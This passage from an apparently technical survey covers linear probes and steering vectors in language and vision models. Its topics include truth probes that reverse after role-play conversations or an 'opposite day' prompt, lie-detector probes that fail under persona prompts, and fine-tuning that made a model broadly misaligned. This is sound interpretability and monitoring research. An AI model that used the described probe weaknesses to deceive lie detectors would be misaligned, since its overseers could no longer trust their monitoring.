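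At different points in a conversation, they added a question and an answer, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer's token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. A logistic regression trained on general questions assigned a score φ(q, a) to answer a after question q, and they summarised the scores as a margin:

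margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)], summed over the questions

where aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question i and aᵢ⁻ the non-factual one. A positive margin means that the probe gives factual answers higher scores overall, and a negative margin means the reverse. The probe's offset cancels in the subtraction, so the margin doesn't change if a conversation makes all answers look equally less factual. Because it is a sum, though, it doesn't reveal how many questions have reversed.

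The first test used a short prompt in which the user declares opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees and then answers two questions wrongly, saying for example that the Earth is larger than the sun. Without this prompt, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers. The separation shrank after the instruction and reversed after the two wrong answers. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, as did both kinds of probe in Qwen3 14B. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes a similar flip in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B when the instructions call for deception.

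Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model considers appropriate. In ordinary conversations the appropriate answer is the true one, so appropriateness and truth are hard to distinguish. They therefore trained a new probe on the same general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by the real facts. To do well on this mixture, a probe needs a direction that stays the same when the model's answers reverse. The results below come from this more robust probe unless stated otherwise.

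### Reversals over a conversation

In one test, Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma a published conversation in which another model discusses its own consciousness. In another test, they gave it a conversation in which a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. Gemma hadn't produced either conversation, but it processed the other model's replies as if they were its own.

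In both cases, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. By the end, the probe rated the claim that the model has subjective experiences as more factual than the denial. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as factuality could be read reliably, and continued through the later layers. People can dispute which answers about consciousness are factual, so the chakras conversation is useful partly because its questions have clearer answers.

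They then ran the consciousness conversation live, using nearly the same user messages but having Gemma generate its own replies. The results were similar, so the reversal doesn't depend on who wrote the replies.

The change can also happen quickly. In a scripted argument, two copies of a language model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In the chakras conversation, adding an exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier statements moved the margin for chakra questions a large part of the way back, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, it also reduced the margin for general facts, although the model still answered about 95% of those questions correctly.

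Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. The margin hardly changed when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model being tested. Unusual content alone therefore isn't enough to produce the larger change. It seems to matter that the model makes the claims in its own voice.

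The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The smallest model may make less use of long contexts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels, was no more reliable. It looks for a direction that gives a question's two answers opposite truth values. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that were at least 90% accurate on general questions without a conversation. After a conversation, even these were often less accurate than chance, including on general questions.

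### Steering before and after the conversation

The margin describes activations at an answer already in the text, so it can't show whether the direction affects the model's answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a separate steering test at the token just before the answer. They found the direction that best predicted whether the correct answer to a general question was "yes", again with and without the opposite-day prompt, and pushed the activation along it.

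Without a preceding conversation, the push made "yes" more likely for questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. A fixed steering vector behaves the same way in toy code C, where the sign of the code depends on the context. For questions about consciousness, however, the push made "yes" more likely both before and after the conversation. A push that has the intended effect in one long conversation may therefore not have it in another.

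The steering test used a different token and direction from those used for the margin. It shows that the effect of an intervention can reverse, but it does not show that the truth direction in the main experiment controls the answers.

### What might have changed

The reversed margins have at least three possible explanations. The model may still distinguish true from false answers, but along a different direction. The probe may always have measured something other than truth, such as which answer fits the model's current role. Or the model's assessment of the facts may have changed.

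Gemma's answers don't settle the matter. The table shows its accuracy on each set of questions:

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

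In the two conversations, the model's answers and the probe's margin change together. On general facts, accuracy and the margin both stay high. On questions about consciousness, accuracy falls from 86.4% to 36.4% and the margin reverses. All three explanations predict this. A model that is playing a role will give the role's answers even if it keeps the facts at another location. A probe that detects the role's answers will change when they do. A model that has changed its assessment will also change its answers.

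Gemma's answers differ from the sturdier probe's readings only on opposite day. Gemma then gets just 11.8% of the general questions right, but the probe can still read the correct answers. The model therefore still represents the facts, and the first probe reversed because its direction partly represented something else. This doesn't show that the same happened in the longer conversations, because training a probe on opposite day makes it robust to only one reason for giving a false answer.

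Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, mainly because of the argument between the two copies. An assessment of the facts that reversed with every change of speaker would be a strange kind of belief. But role-play is compatible with both other explanations, because the role could determine where the model stores the facts, or the probe could be reading the role's opinion.

### Evidence from personas

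Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues provide evidence in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that many probes measure something other than truth. They prompted three models to adopt 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly without a persona and wrongly with one. They inserted both the correct and the wrong answer after the same persona prompt, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising the persona.

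Many existing probes did much worse under these conditions. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe based on the follow-up question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built cases in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. For example, when the prompt requires square brackets, the correct answer to 7 + 6 is written "(13)" and the wrong answer "[11]". All but one of the existing probes tended to rank the wrong answer higher, so they had learned to detect compliance with instructions at least as much as truth.

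They also trained a new linear probe on examples in which the prompt calls for the wrong answer. Under the persona prompts, its AUROC was 0.98 in Llama 3.3 70B, 0.90 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.99 in Gemma 4 31B. So at least for these personas, a single fixed direction still separates true from false when the model says something false.

The result for Gemma 3 27B is hard to reconcile with the conversation study, which used the same model. Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their probe on prompts that require wrong answers, and it still reversed. Several differences between the studies might explain this. Von Klinski and colleagues used a single prompt instead of a long conversation, read the token that ends the model's turn instead of the answer itself, and chose only facts that the model reliably knew. Their tests may also miss some of the properties that a probe can track instead of truth.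 In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all these tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 under the persona prompts.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, add tests of behaviour. They compared false claims that a historical figure would have believed with false claims the figure would have rejected. For Darwin, one of the believed claims was that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. Prompting a model to play such a figure changed what it said but had little effect on its representation of truth. Fine-tuning could have a much larger effect. The following results are for Llama 3.3 70B, with the change in the probe's score on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one:

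| Training | Change in score | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| On answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| On a character's values and self-descriptions | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| On narrowly harmful data, which made the model broadly misaligned | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows are about beliefs of historical figures. In the third row, the change in score is for false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the two behavioural rates cover a wider range of false claims, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. All three rows involve changes to the model's weights, so they aren't examples of a location that depends on context. They do suggest that a model whose assessment has changed would defend the false claim and draw conclusions from it, and that the probe's score would also rise. The training in the third row also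 rotated the truth direction, with a cosine of about 0.58 between the old and new directions. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model because the rotation alone could have changed the old probe's score.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions if the role is right about some questions and wrong about others, so that truth and the role's answer vary independently. An experiment could use questions that Gemma reliably answers correctly without a conversation, and insert both answers at several points in a long conversation:

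1. Apply a fixed probe trained on examples in which truth is unrelated to compliance, likelihood and the speaker's opinion. If it continues to rank true answers higher, the earlier probe was measuring something else.
2. If it fails, train a new probe inside the conversation on some questions and test it on others. If the new probe works along a different direction, the location of truth has moved.
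3. If both fail, test whether the model defends the false claims and reasons from them after the role-play has ended. If it does, its assessment has probably changed.

The third step needs the behavioural test because a failed probe can't show that information is missing. The second step needs a role that is sometimes right because, if the role were wrong about every question, a new probe could succeed just by detecting the role's answer and reversing it.

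Von Klinski and colleagues' persona test resembles the first step, but it uses single prompts. Running their probe on Lampinen and colleagues' conversations would be a natural start, because both studies used Gemma 3 27B.

### Words that take on a new arrangement

Context can also rearrange a model's representations of ordinary words. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. Llama-3.1-8B received only a long list of words produced by a random walk on the grid, in which each step moves to a neighbouring word.

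The researchers averaged each word's activations over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot resembled the grid. When the researchers arranged the words in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26, the two words were on almost opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

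To measure the change without relying on a plot, they calculated

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of words

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E is small when neighbours have similar activations. It fell as the context grew, and reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next steps.

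The days of the week behaved differently. Models already represent them as a ring, and Park and colleagues gave them a new order in the context. The usual ring remained in the two strongest directions, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the new order well. New information can therefore occupy new directions without displacing the old. A fixed probe for the usual order might then continue to work without detecting that the model was using another one.

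*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found similar rearrangements in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. In some combinations of model and arrangement, the new structure appeared early and then deteriorated.

Researchers disagree about whether the model infers the whole arrangement. According to *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026), Andy Arditi has argued that induction heads explain the results, because they can predict the next word from earlier steps in the list without representing the grid. Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words, and found both structures in perpendicular directions of Llama-3.1-8B. The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it seems, because principal component analysis always produces perpendicular directions. Their version of the energy measure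 also rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828, whereas a better match would have lowered it.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' interventions are more convincing. They added the average difference between grid and ring activations at the last word of a ring text. This moved the model's predictions 45% of the way towards those for a grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Replacing the whole activation in late layers also shifted predictions towards grid neighbours that had never appeared next to each other in the text being changed. They conclude that induction and a representation of the overall structure probably work together.

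### Whether "three" has one direction in images

In vision models, the kind of image can act as the selector. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) examined 46 models to test whether the change from two to three has the same direction in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

Within each kind of image, they matched every image of a two with a similar image of a three and subtracted the activations. They then measured the cosine between each difference and the average of the others. To test transfer, they used the average from one kind of image and the differences from another, and compared the results with those for random pairs of images. The table shows how often the cosine was reliably above the random level, including for some of the other changes they studied:

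| Change | Within one kind of image | Between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |

The models almost always had a direction for the change within each kind of image, but that direction often differed from one kind to another. Sonthalia and colleagues call this fragmented linearity. It was rare for animals and age, perhaps because their visual signs are similar across kinds of image. A horse has much the same shape in a photo and a sketch, whereas a handwritten 3 looks nothing like three fingers.

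Training makes a large difference. For the change from two to three, a vision transformer trained on labelled images showed no reliable transfer in 8 of 12 pairings. CLIP, which learns from images with captions, showed some transfer in all 12. Captions might help because they can use the same word for different-looking images, but the models differ in other ways too.

Even in CLIP, the transfer was far from complete. Its cosines ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind of image, but only from 0.08 to 0.29 between kinds. Noise in the individual differences lowers both figures, so dividing the between-kind cosine by the within-kind cosine gives a rough estimate of how closely the directions themselves agree. This ratio is 0.23/0.66, or about 0.35, for fingers and handwritten digits in CLIP, and 0.04/0.59, or about 0.07, for dots and fingers in the vision transformer.

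These directions are closer to perpendicular than to opposite. A probe trained only on fingers would therefore often perform near chance on digits, whereas the early-layer truth probes were consistently wrong on negated statements. Across the 46 models, probes transferred better between kinds of image when the directions were more closely aligned.

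## Steering vectors that fail on some inputs, and steering that adapts

A fixed steering vector can have opposite effects at different points in one conversation, and in a mixture-of-experts model it can change which experts run. Even on short prompts in a dense model, its effect varies widely between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured this variation for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, including a preference for immediate rewards, such as 10 dollars now over 100 dollars in a week.

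For each behaviour, Braun took 250 questions with two possible answers, appended each answer in turn, and averaged the difference between the two activations at layer 13 to get a steering vector. Braun added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured the change in the score gap between the two answers. The vectors worked on average, but on about a third of the questions they pushed the model away from the intended answer. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

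Other ways of finding a direction have similar problems. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered Llama 3.1 with directions from sparse autoencoders and found that the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context.

### What predicts success

Braun found two measures that predict how well a behaviour can be steered. The first is agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation differences of the individual training questions. The second is how well the steering vector separates the two kinds of answer:

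d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two classes along the vector, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Across the 36 behaviours, both measures had a statistically significant correlation with the average effect and with the share of questions pushed the wrong way.

How closely the questions' differences agree varies considerably between behaviours. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it is shorter when they point in different directions and partly cancel. A single question's difference is about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least.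 The average cosine between two questions' differences would be roughly the square of that, or about 0.25 and below 0.06, so they have little in common even for the most steerable behaviours.

The cosines can be low even if the behaviour has one fixed direction. Many of these questions label the answers A and B, so each difference also includes the step from one letter to the other, and the sign of that step depends on which letter matches the behaviour. The step cancels in a balanced average but still lowers the cosines. Earlier work on the same datasets had already traced part of the unreliability to the model's preference for particular answer tokens. Braun considers this one case of a more general disagreement between directions.

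Increasing agreement didn't make steering more reliable either. Braun tried seven types of training prompt. When the prompts used an instruction to call for the behaviour and had no answer appended, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs usually gave almost the same vector as the full data. Yet no prompt type was clearly better than the others, and each shifted the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of the test questions. Agreement therefore seems to indicate which behaviours are easy to steer, but doesn't seem to be what makes them easy. However, the test questions all used the original format, which may have put the other prompt types at a disadvantage.

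Vectors from different prompt types mostly worked on the same behaviours, even though some were almost perpendicular to each other. Their effects on individual questions were much less correlated, and sometimes negatively correlated, so one vector can work on a question where another fails.

For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two classes overlapped along the steering vector, but a trained linear classifier still separated them. This separation is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun measured it on the classifier's own training data, and a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

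### Strength, entanglement and unusual activations

Besides a direction that changes with context, Braun considers several other possible causes:

- Inputs may need pushes of different strengths.
- The vector may be entangled with other features, so that it changes them too.
- The push may produce activations outside the range that later layers encountered in training.

Braun argues that steering strength is not the main problem, because the lengths of the individual difference vectors cluster around one value for each behaviour, and their relative spread is similar for easy and hard behaviours. This evidence is indirect, since the lengths measure how far apart the two answers are but not how much steering is needed to affect the later layers.

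The cases where steering has the opposite of its intended effect are a better argument. If later layers respond roughly linearly, a badly chosen strength makes the effect too small or too large but doesn't reverse it. Entanglement can reverse it, for example when a vector also favours the letter A, which helps if the desired answer is A and hurts if it is B. Steering could also have unpredictable effects if it pushes activations outside their usual range, especially when the push is strong.

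Braun concludes that a single added vector is too simple for some behaviours. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, so it can't establish whether these behaviours have several directions, a non-linear code, or one direction that the training data doesn't isolate.

### A cylinder around each input

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain uneven steering without assuming that a concept's direction moves. In their account, every concept has a fixed direction, but these directions overlap. Changing an output so that it expresses a new concept usually changes other concepts too, so the difference between the old and new representations is a mixture:

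v_d = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …

where aᵢ is the direction of concept i and αᵢ is how much it has to change for this input. The direction of v_d is the axis of the cylinder. Each input needs its own mixture and so has its own axis.

For example, suppose "French" has the direction (1, 0) and "formal" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Making a text French and more formal requires the change (1.6, 0.8), while making it French and less formal requires (0.4, −0.8). These two changes are perpendicular. The activation differences that Braun compared could therefore point in different directions even if each concept's direction were the same for every input.

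Gao and colleagues split each concept's contribution into a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel, because the contributions add up to v_d. In the first text, the perpendicular parts are (0.2, −0.4) for "French" and (−0.2, 0.4) for "formal". With many concepts, Gao and colleagues summarise the perpendicular parts by a plane that contains the target concept's part and the main direction of the other concepts' parts.

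A steering vector averaged over many inputs rarely lies exactly along a new input's axis, so it also has a component in this plane. According to the account, this component helps if the target concept dominates it, and delays or suppresses the target concept if other concepts dominate. Sensitive sectors are the directions in the plane that help.

Gao and colleagues tested three predictions with 100 concepts, such as C/C++ syntax, in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Another language model judged whether each output expressed the concept or had become nonsense.

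**The perpendicular component makes the concept appear sooner but also corrupts the text sooner.** Both effects weakened as Gao and colleagues shrank this component. But shrinking it also shortens the whole vector, which should weaken both effects under almost any account of steering.

**The size of the effect depends on the angle θ between the steering vector and the axis.** The proposed formula is

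steerability ∝ ‖v_d‖^(m+n) · sinᵐθ · cosⁿθ

If the formula is right, its correlation with measured steerability should have a single peak as the exponents vary, and it did. This is modest support, because the formula assumes the two components' effects multiply, and the exponents are fitted to the data.

**You can't tell from the axis which sectors are sensitive.** Two inputs with similar axes may therefore respond quite differently to the same vector. Across pairs of inputs, the similarity of their difference vectors was almost uncorrelated with the similarity of their responses (−0.03 in Gemma-2B-IT and 0.02 in the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct), but random variation in the responses would give the same result. Gao and colleagues also offer a proof, which relies on different mixtures being able to produce the same v_d when there are more concepts than dimensions. But the proof allows any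 mixture, and it may be possible to recover the mixture if only a few concepts change at a time, as superposition requires.

They also mapped the cylinder around individual inputs. For each input, they optimised steering vectors of 20 lengths to produce a target sentence, then took the main direction of these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane. In Gemma, the average loss on the target sentence varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 around it, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for random directions. The direction within the plane therefore matters, but far less than the distance along the axis. Any smooth loss that isn't flat has a higher and a lower side in a small plane, so finding these sides doesn't show that a mixture of concepts causes them.

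Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that can't be verified directly, but it coherently explains how steering could be uneven even if every concept has a fixed direction.

### Choosing a direction by nearest cluster

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, start from the opposite assumption, that the best direction depends on where an activation lies. Their method takes labelled examples that express or violate a concept, such as true and false answers, and works as follows:

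1. Record the output of every attention head at the last token of each example. Train a linear probe on each head and keep the heads with the most accurate probes.
2. In each of these heads, sort the positive activations into two to six clusters, and the negative ones into the same number.
3. Pair each negative cluster with a positive one. Subtracting the negative centre from the positive centre gives one direction per pair. Choose the pairing that makes these directions as parallel as possible.
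4. When the model generates text, find the cluster centre nearest to the head's current activation and add the direction of its pair.

The output is a steered activation for each selected head. In a variant, the last step instead chooses the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, which changes the activation's direction as little as possible.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on TruthfulQA with six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The score is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, since a model could otherwise do well by refusing to answer. These are averages over the six models:

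| Steering | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Fixed vector in each selected head | 0.66 |
| Spectral editing (the same linear maps for every input) | 0.71 |
| Nearest cluster | 0.73 |
| Smallest perpendicular component | 0.75 |
| Nearest positive and nearest negative cluster, without pairing | 0.70 |
| Without pairing, number of clusters chosen for each head | 0.66 |

The gain over a fixed vector is largest in Llama 2 7B, where the fixed vector raised the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45% and the nearest-cluster method lowered it to 20%. Spectral editing, which doesn't select anything based on the input, did better than both adaptive versions in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

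The results on other tasks, all with Llama 3 8B, are mixed. The nearest-cluster method turned left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones in 46% of cases, compared with 37% for the fixed vector. On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, 85% of responses were safe with the nearest-cluster method, 79% with the fixed vector, and 92% with a single fixed direction from a sparse autoencoder. A well-chosen fixed direction can thus outperform an adaptive method, although the autoencoder's direction for political opinions hardly ever worked.

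### Predicting the vector with a small network

In Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), *Learning to Steer*, a small network computes a new vector for every input. They developed the method for LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Training requires images and questions, along with a desired and an undesired response to each:

1. Append each response to the question, run the model on both versions, and subtract the last-token activations at a middle layer. The difference is the target vector for this question.
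2. Run the question without a response and record its last-token activation.
3. Train a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to predict the target vector from this activation.

For a new image and question, the network outputs a vector, and the method adds this vector at every token the model generates. The appended responses are no longer needed.

One test used images that asked for help with something harmful or for legal, financial or medical advice. The model was supposed to refuse the harmful requests and to recommend a human expert for the others. The first row gives the average share of responses that a safety classifier rated unsafe, over a range of thresholds. The second gives the share of advice questions for which the model recommended an expert:

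| | No steering | Random vector | Fixed vector, refusal only | Fixed vector, both behaviours | Predicted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 27.6% | 18.3% | 8.9% | 16.1% | 8.2% |
| Expert recommended | 25.0% | 22.4% | 27.6% | 32.9% | 39.5% |

The predicted vector does best on both measures, but a fixed refusal vector is nearly as good at preventing unsafe responses. If the test set for expert recommendations had 76 questions, which would fit the percentages, the predicted vector's lead over the best fixed one would be only five answers. A random vector also made responses considerably safer, so some of the drop in unsafe responses may come from disturbing the model.

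Parekh and colleagues also asked the model whether certain objects were in a picture. On the hardest set of questions, accuracy was 77.0% without steering, 76.2% with a fixed vector and 79.2% with the predicted vector. Target vectors computed from the known correct answers reached 83.4%.

### Choosing the layer for each input

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, vary the layer instead of the direction. They start with training prompts and a way to compute a steering vector at every layer:

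1. Steer each prompt at every layer in turn, with seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.
2. At each layer, fit a line to the preference for the desired answer as a function of strength. The slope of this line is the steerability.
3. Label each prompt with the layer that has the highest steerability.
4. Convert the prompts into vectors with a separate text-embedding model, and train a small network to predict the best layer from them.

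For a new prompt, the network outputs a layer, and the method adds that layer's vector at the last token.

On 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, choosing the best layer for each question in hindsight raised steerability by 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. These figures are upper limits, because the best of 32 or 40 layers can never be worse than a layer fixed in advance. The real test is how well the network predicts the layer for new questions. The table gives the steerability, with the share of questions on which it was positive in brackets:

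| Vector and layer | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, fixed layer | 1.26 (75%) | 1.49 (83%) |
| Difference of means, predicted layer | 1.50 (85%) | 1.68 (85%) |
| Predicted vector, fixed layer | 2.10 (90%) | 1.89 (88%) |
| Predicted vector, predicted layer | 2.36 (92%) | 2.07 (92%) |

The actual gains with the difference-of-means vector are 19% and 12%, well below the upper limits. Gadgil and colleagues also found gains when they added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompts, and in the larger Qwen3-32B.

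### Whether the gains show that the feature moves

An adaptive method can beat a fixed vector even if the feature is in the same place on every input. Suppose a model gives the desired answer when a feature's value is above zero, and that the value is −1 on one input and −3 on another. A push of 2 is enough for the first input but not the second, and a push of 4 works for both but may corrupt the output on the first. A method that adjusts the strength for each input would do better than either fixed push without changing the direction.

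Differences in steering strength are unlikely to explain the nearest-cluster method's gains. In four of the six models, the fixed vector and the nearest-cluster method performed best with the same number of heads and the same strength, and the nearest-cluster method scored between 0.025 and 0.218 higher. In these cases the two methods differ only in direction, provided the cluster directions are scaled to the same length as the fixed one.

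The number of available directions doesn't explain the gains either. Without the pairing step, the method can combine any positive cluster with any negative one, yet its score falls. When each head also has its own number of clusters, the method does no better than a fixed vector. But there is still no control in which the method uses the same cluster direction on every input or picks one at random, so the gain could come from cluster directions that are better than the overall average rather than from matching them to the input.

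The predicted vectors are harder to interpret because the network may have learned to answer the questions. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions about objects and "no" for the rest. The target vector therefore points from "no" to "yes" in half the cases and the opposite way in the others, so the two directions largely cancel in a fixed average. Predicting the target vector for each question requires determining whether the object is in the picture. The network's advantage over the fixed average could come from this extra training, even if "yes" always has the same direction.

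The same problem affects Gadgil and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, where the network can learn which letter matches the behaviour. Replacing the difference-of-means vector with a predicted one at a fixed layer raised the share of questions steered in the right direction from 75% to 90% in Llama and from 83% to 88% in Qwen. With full written answers instead of letters, the share rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for truthfulness. For safety, it rose by 2 points in Qwen and fell by 4 in Llama. The smaller gains are consistent with the network having learned the letters, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

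In the safety test with images, the desired behaviour depends on the input: the model should refuse some requests and recommend a doctor for others. These behaviours would need different vectors even if each had a fixed direction. A simpler method would be to classify the request and then apply one of two fixed vectors. If this worked as well as the network that predicts a vector for each input, there would be little reason to use the network.

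Steerability scores alone can't show whether layer selection does more than change the steering strength, because vectors from different layers can have different lengths, and doubling a vector's length roughly doubles the slope. The sign of the slope is more informative, because changing the strength doesn't turn a negative slope positive. In Llama with the difference-of-means vector, layer selection raised the share of questions with a positive slope from 75% to 85%, so for some questions it must have done more than adjust the strength.

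Even so, the best layer for a push isn't necessarily the one where the feature is. Gadgil and colleagues construct a model with a vocabulary of four tokens, in which steering works best at the first layer for two of the tokens and at the second for the other two. A ReLU between the layers can block a push on one input and let it through on another, so the best layer can vary even if the feature's direction at each layer is the same for every input.

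## Finding out whether a location varies, and reading it when it does

Adaptive steering can beat a fixed vector for many reasons, so its gains are weak evidence that a feature's location varies. Comparing probes across contexts is a more direct test, but it requires guessing the selector, such as whose turn it is or whether a sentence contains "not", and labeling each input with the selector's value.

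### A test in six steps

Choose a layer and a token position, then:

1. Train a linear probe for the feature in each context separately.
2. Measure the cosine between the probes' weight vectors.
3. Test each probe in every other context.
4. Train one linear probe on all contexts together, with equally many examples from each.
5. Train a probe that may also use the selector. If c is 0 or 1, its score can be w·h + c(u·h) + ac + b, so that its direction is w in one context and w + u in the other.
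6. Check with interchange interventions that the network uses these directions. Some of the interventions should copy part of an activation from one context into another.

Logistic regression gives these results on the earlier toy codes, in which the directions d₀ and d₁ are two slots for a value v. The last column assumes that the later layer reads only the slot that c selects.

| Code | Cosine | Probe in the other context | One probe for all contexts | Probe with selector | Copying the d₀ component from a run with c = 0 to one with c = 1 |
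|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | v takes the copied value |
| A: spare slot empty | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | v doesn't change |
| B: spare slot in use | 0 | 50% | 75% | 100% | v doesn't change, but the other value does |
| C: sign flips | −1 | 0% | 50% | 100% | v takes the opposite of the copied value |

Codes A and B look identical until step 4, which tests whether a fixed probe is good enough in practice. Real codes rarely match a row exactly. The early-layer truth probes that ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards come close to code C in step 3.

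With two contexts and a known selector, step 5 just combines the probes from step 1, so it should do about as well as they do. Step 5 is a harder test if the probe has to read c from the activation, or if one rule has to supply the directions for many contexts.

If the probes fail even in their own contexts, the test can't show whether the location varies, and the value may simply be at another token. Tang and colleagues found no consistent record of the contents of all boxes at the final token of Llama-3.1-70B, as in CodeLlama. They also probed the tokens that name a box in each operation, using a separate yes-or-no probe for each of 100 objects. Testing several tokens this way is sensible before concluding that a model lacks the information.

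### When two probes differ for other reasons

A low cosine in step 2 can be an artefact of scarce data. Suppose that the two classes differ by a vector u in both contexts, and that activations vary around each class's mean with a standard deviation of σ in each of D dimensions. If each context provides n examples per class, the cosine between the two difference-of-means directions will be about

‖u‖² / (‖u‖² + 2Dσ²/n)

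although the true direction is the same. With 4,096 dimensions, a difference of 4σ and 50 examples per class, this is only 0.09. With 5,000 examples per class, it is 0.91. Real activations don't vary equally in all dimensions, so the exact numbers will differ, but the remedy is the same. Split the data from one context in half, train a probe on each half, and use the cosine between these two probes as the ceiling for comparisons between contexts.

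Two random directions in D dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πD)), which is 0.10 in 64 dimensions and 0.012 in 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 between directions from different contexts can therefore be far above chance in a language model.

Google's AlphaEarth model uses satellite images to describe each place on land with 64 numbers. In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) trained linear probes to predict properties such as rainfall and elevation from these numbers. They did this across the continental United States, within five regions, and among the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 places. They concluded that the directions the probes found rotate substantially from place to place. But each probe at the smallest scale had only 100 examples for fitting 64 weights, so some of the rotation at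 that scale may be noise.

Correlations in the training data can also change the direction a probe learns. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) examined probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, in the image network ResNet50. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected images without a horse that the horse probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to tell them from other images without a horse. None of the second probe's training images contained a horse, yet probes trained this way detected their objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes (chance is 50%).

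The two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Part of this similarity arises because the second probe was trained on images that the first had selected. The result still suggests that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that tend to accompany an object. If horses stand in fields in one context and in stables in another, horse probes trained in the two contexts could point in different directions even though the network has only one direction for "horse".

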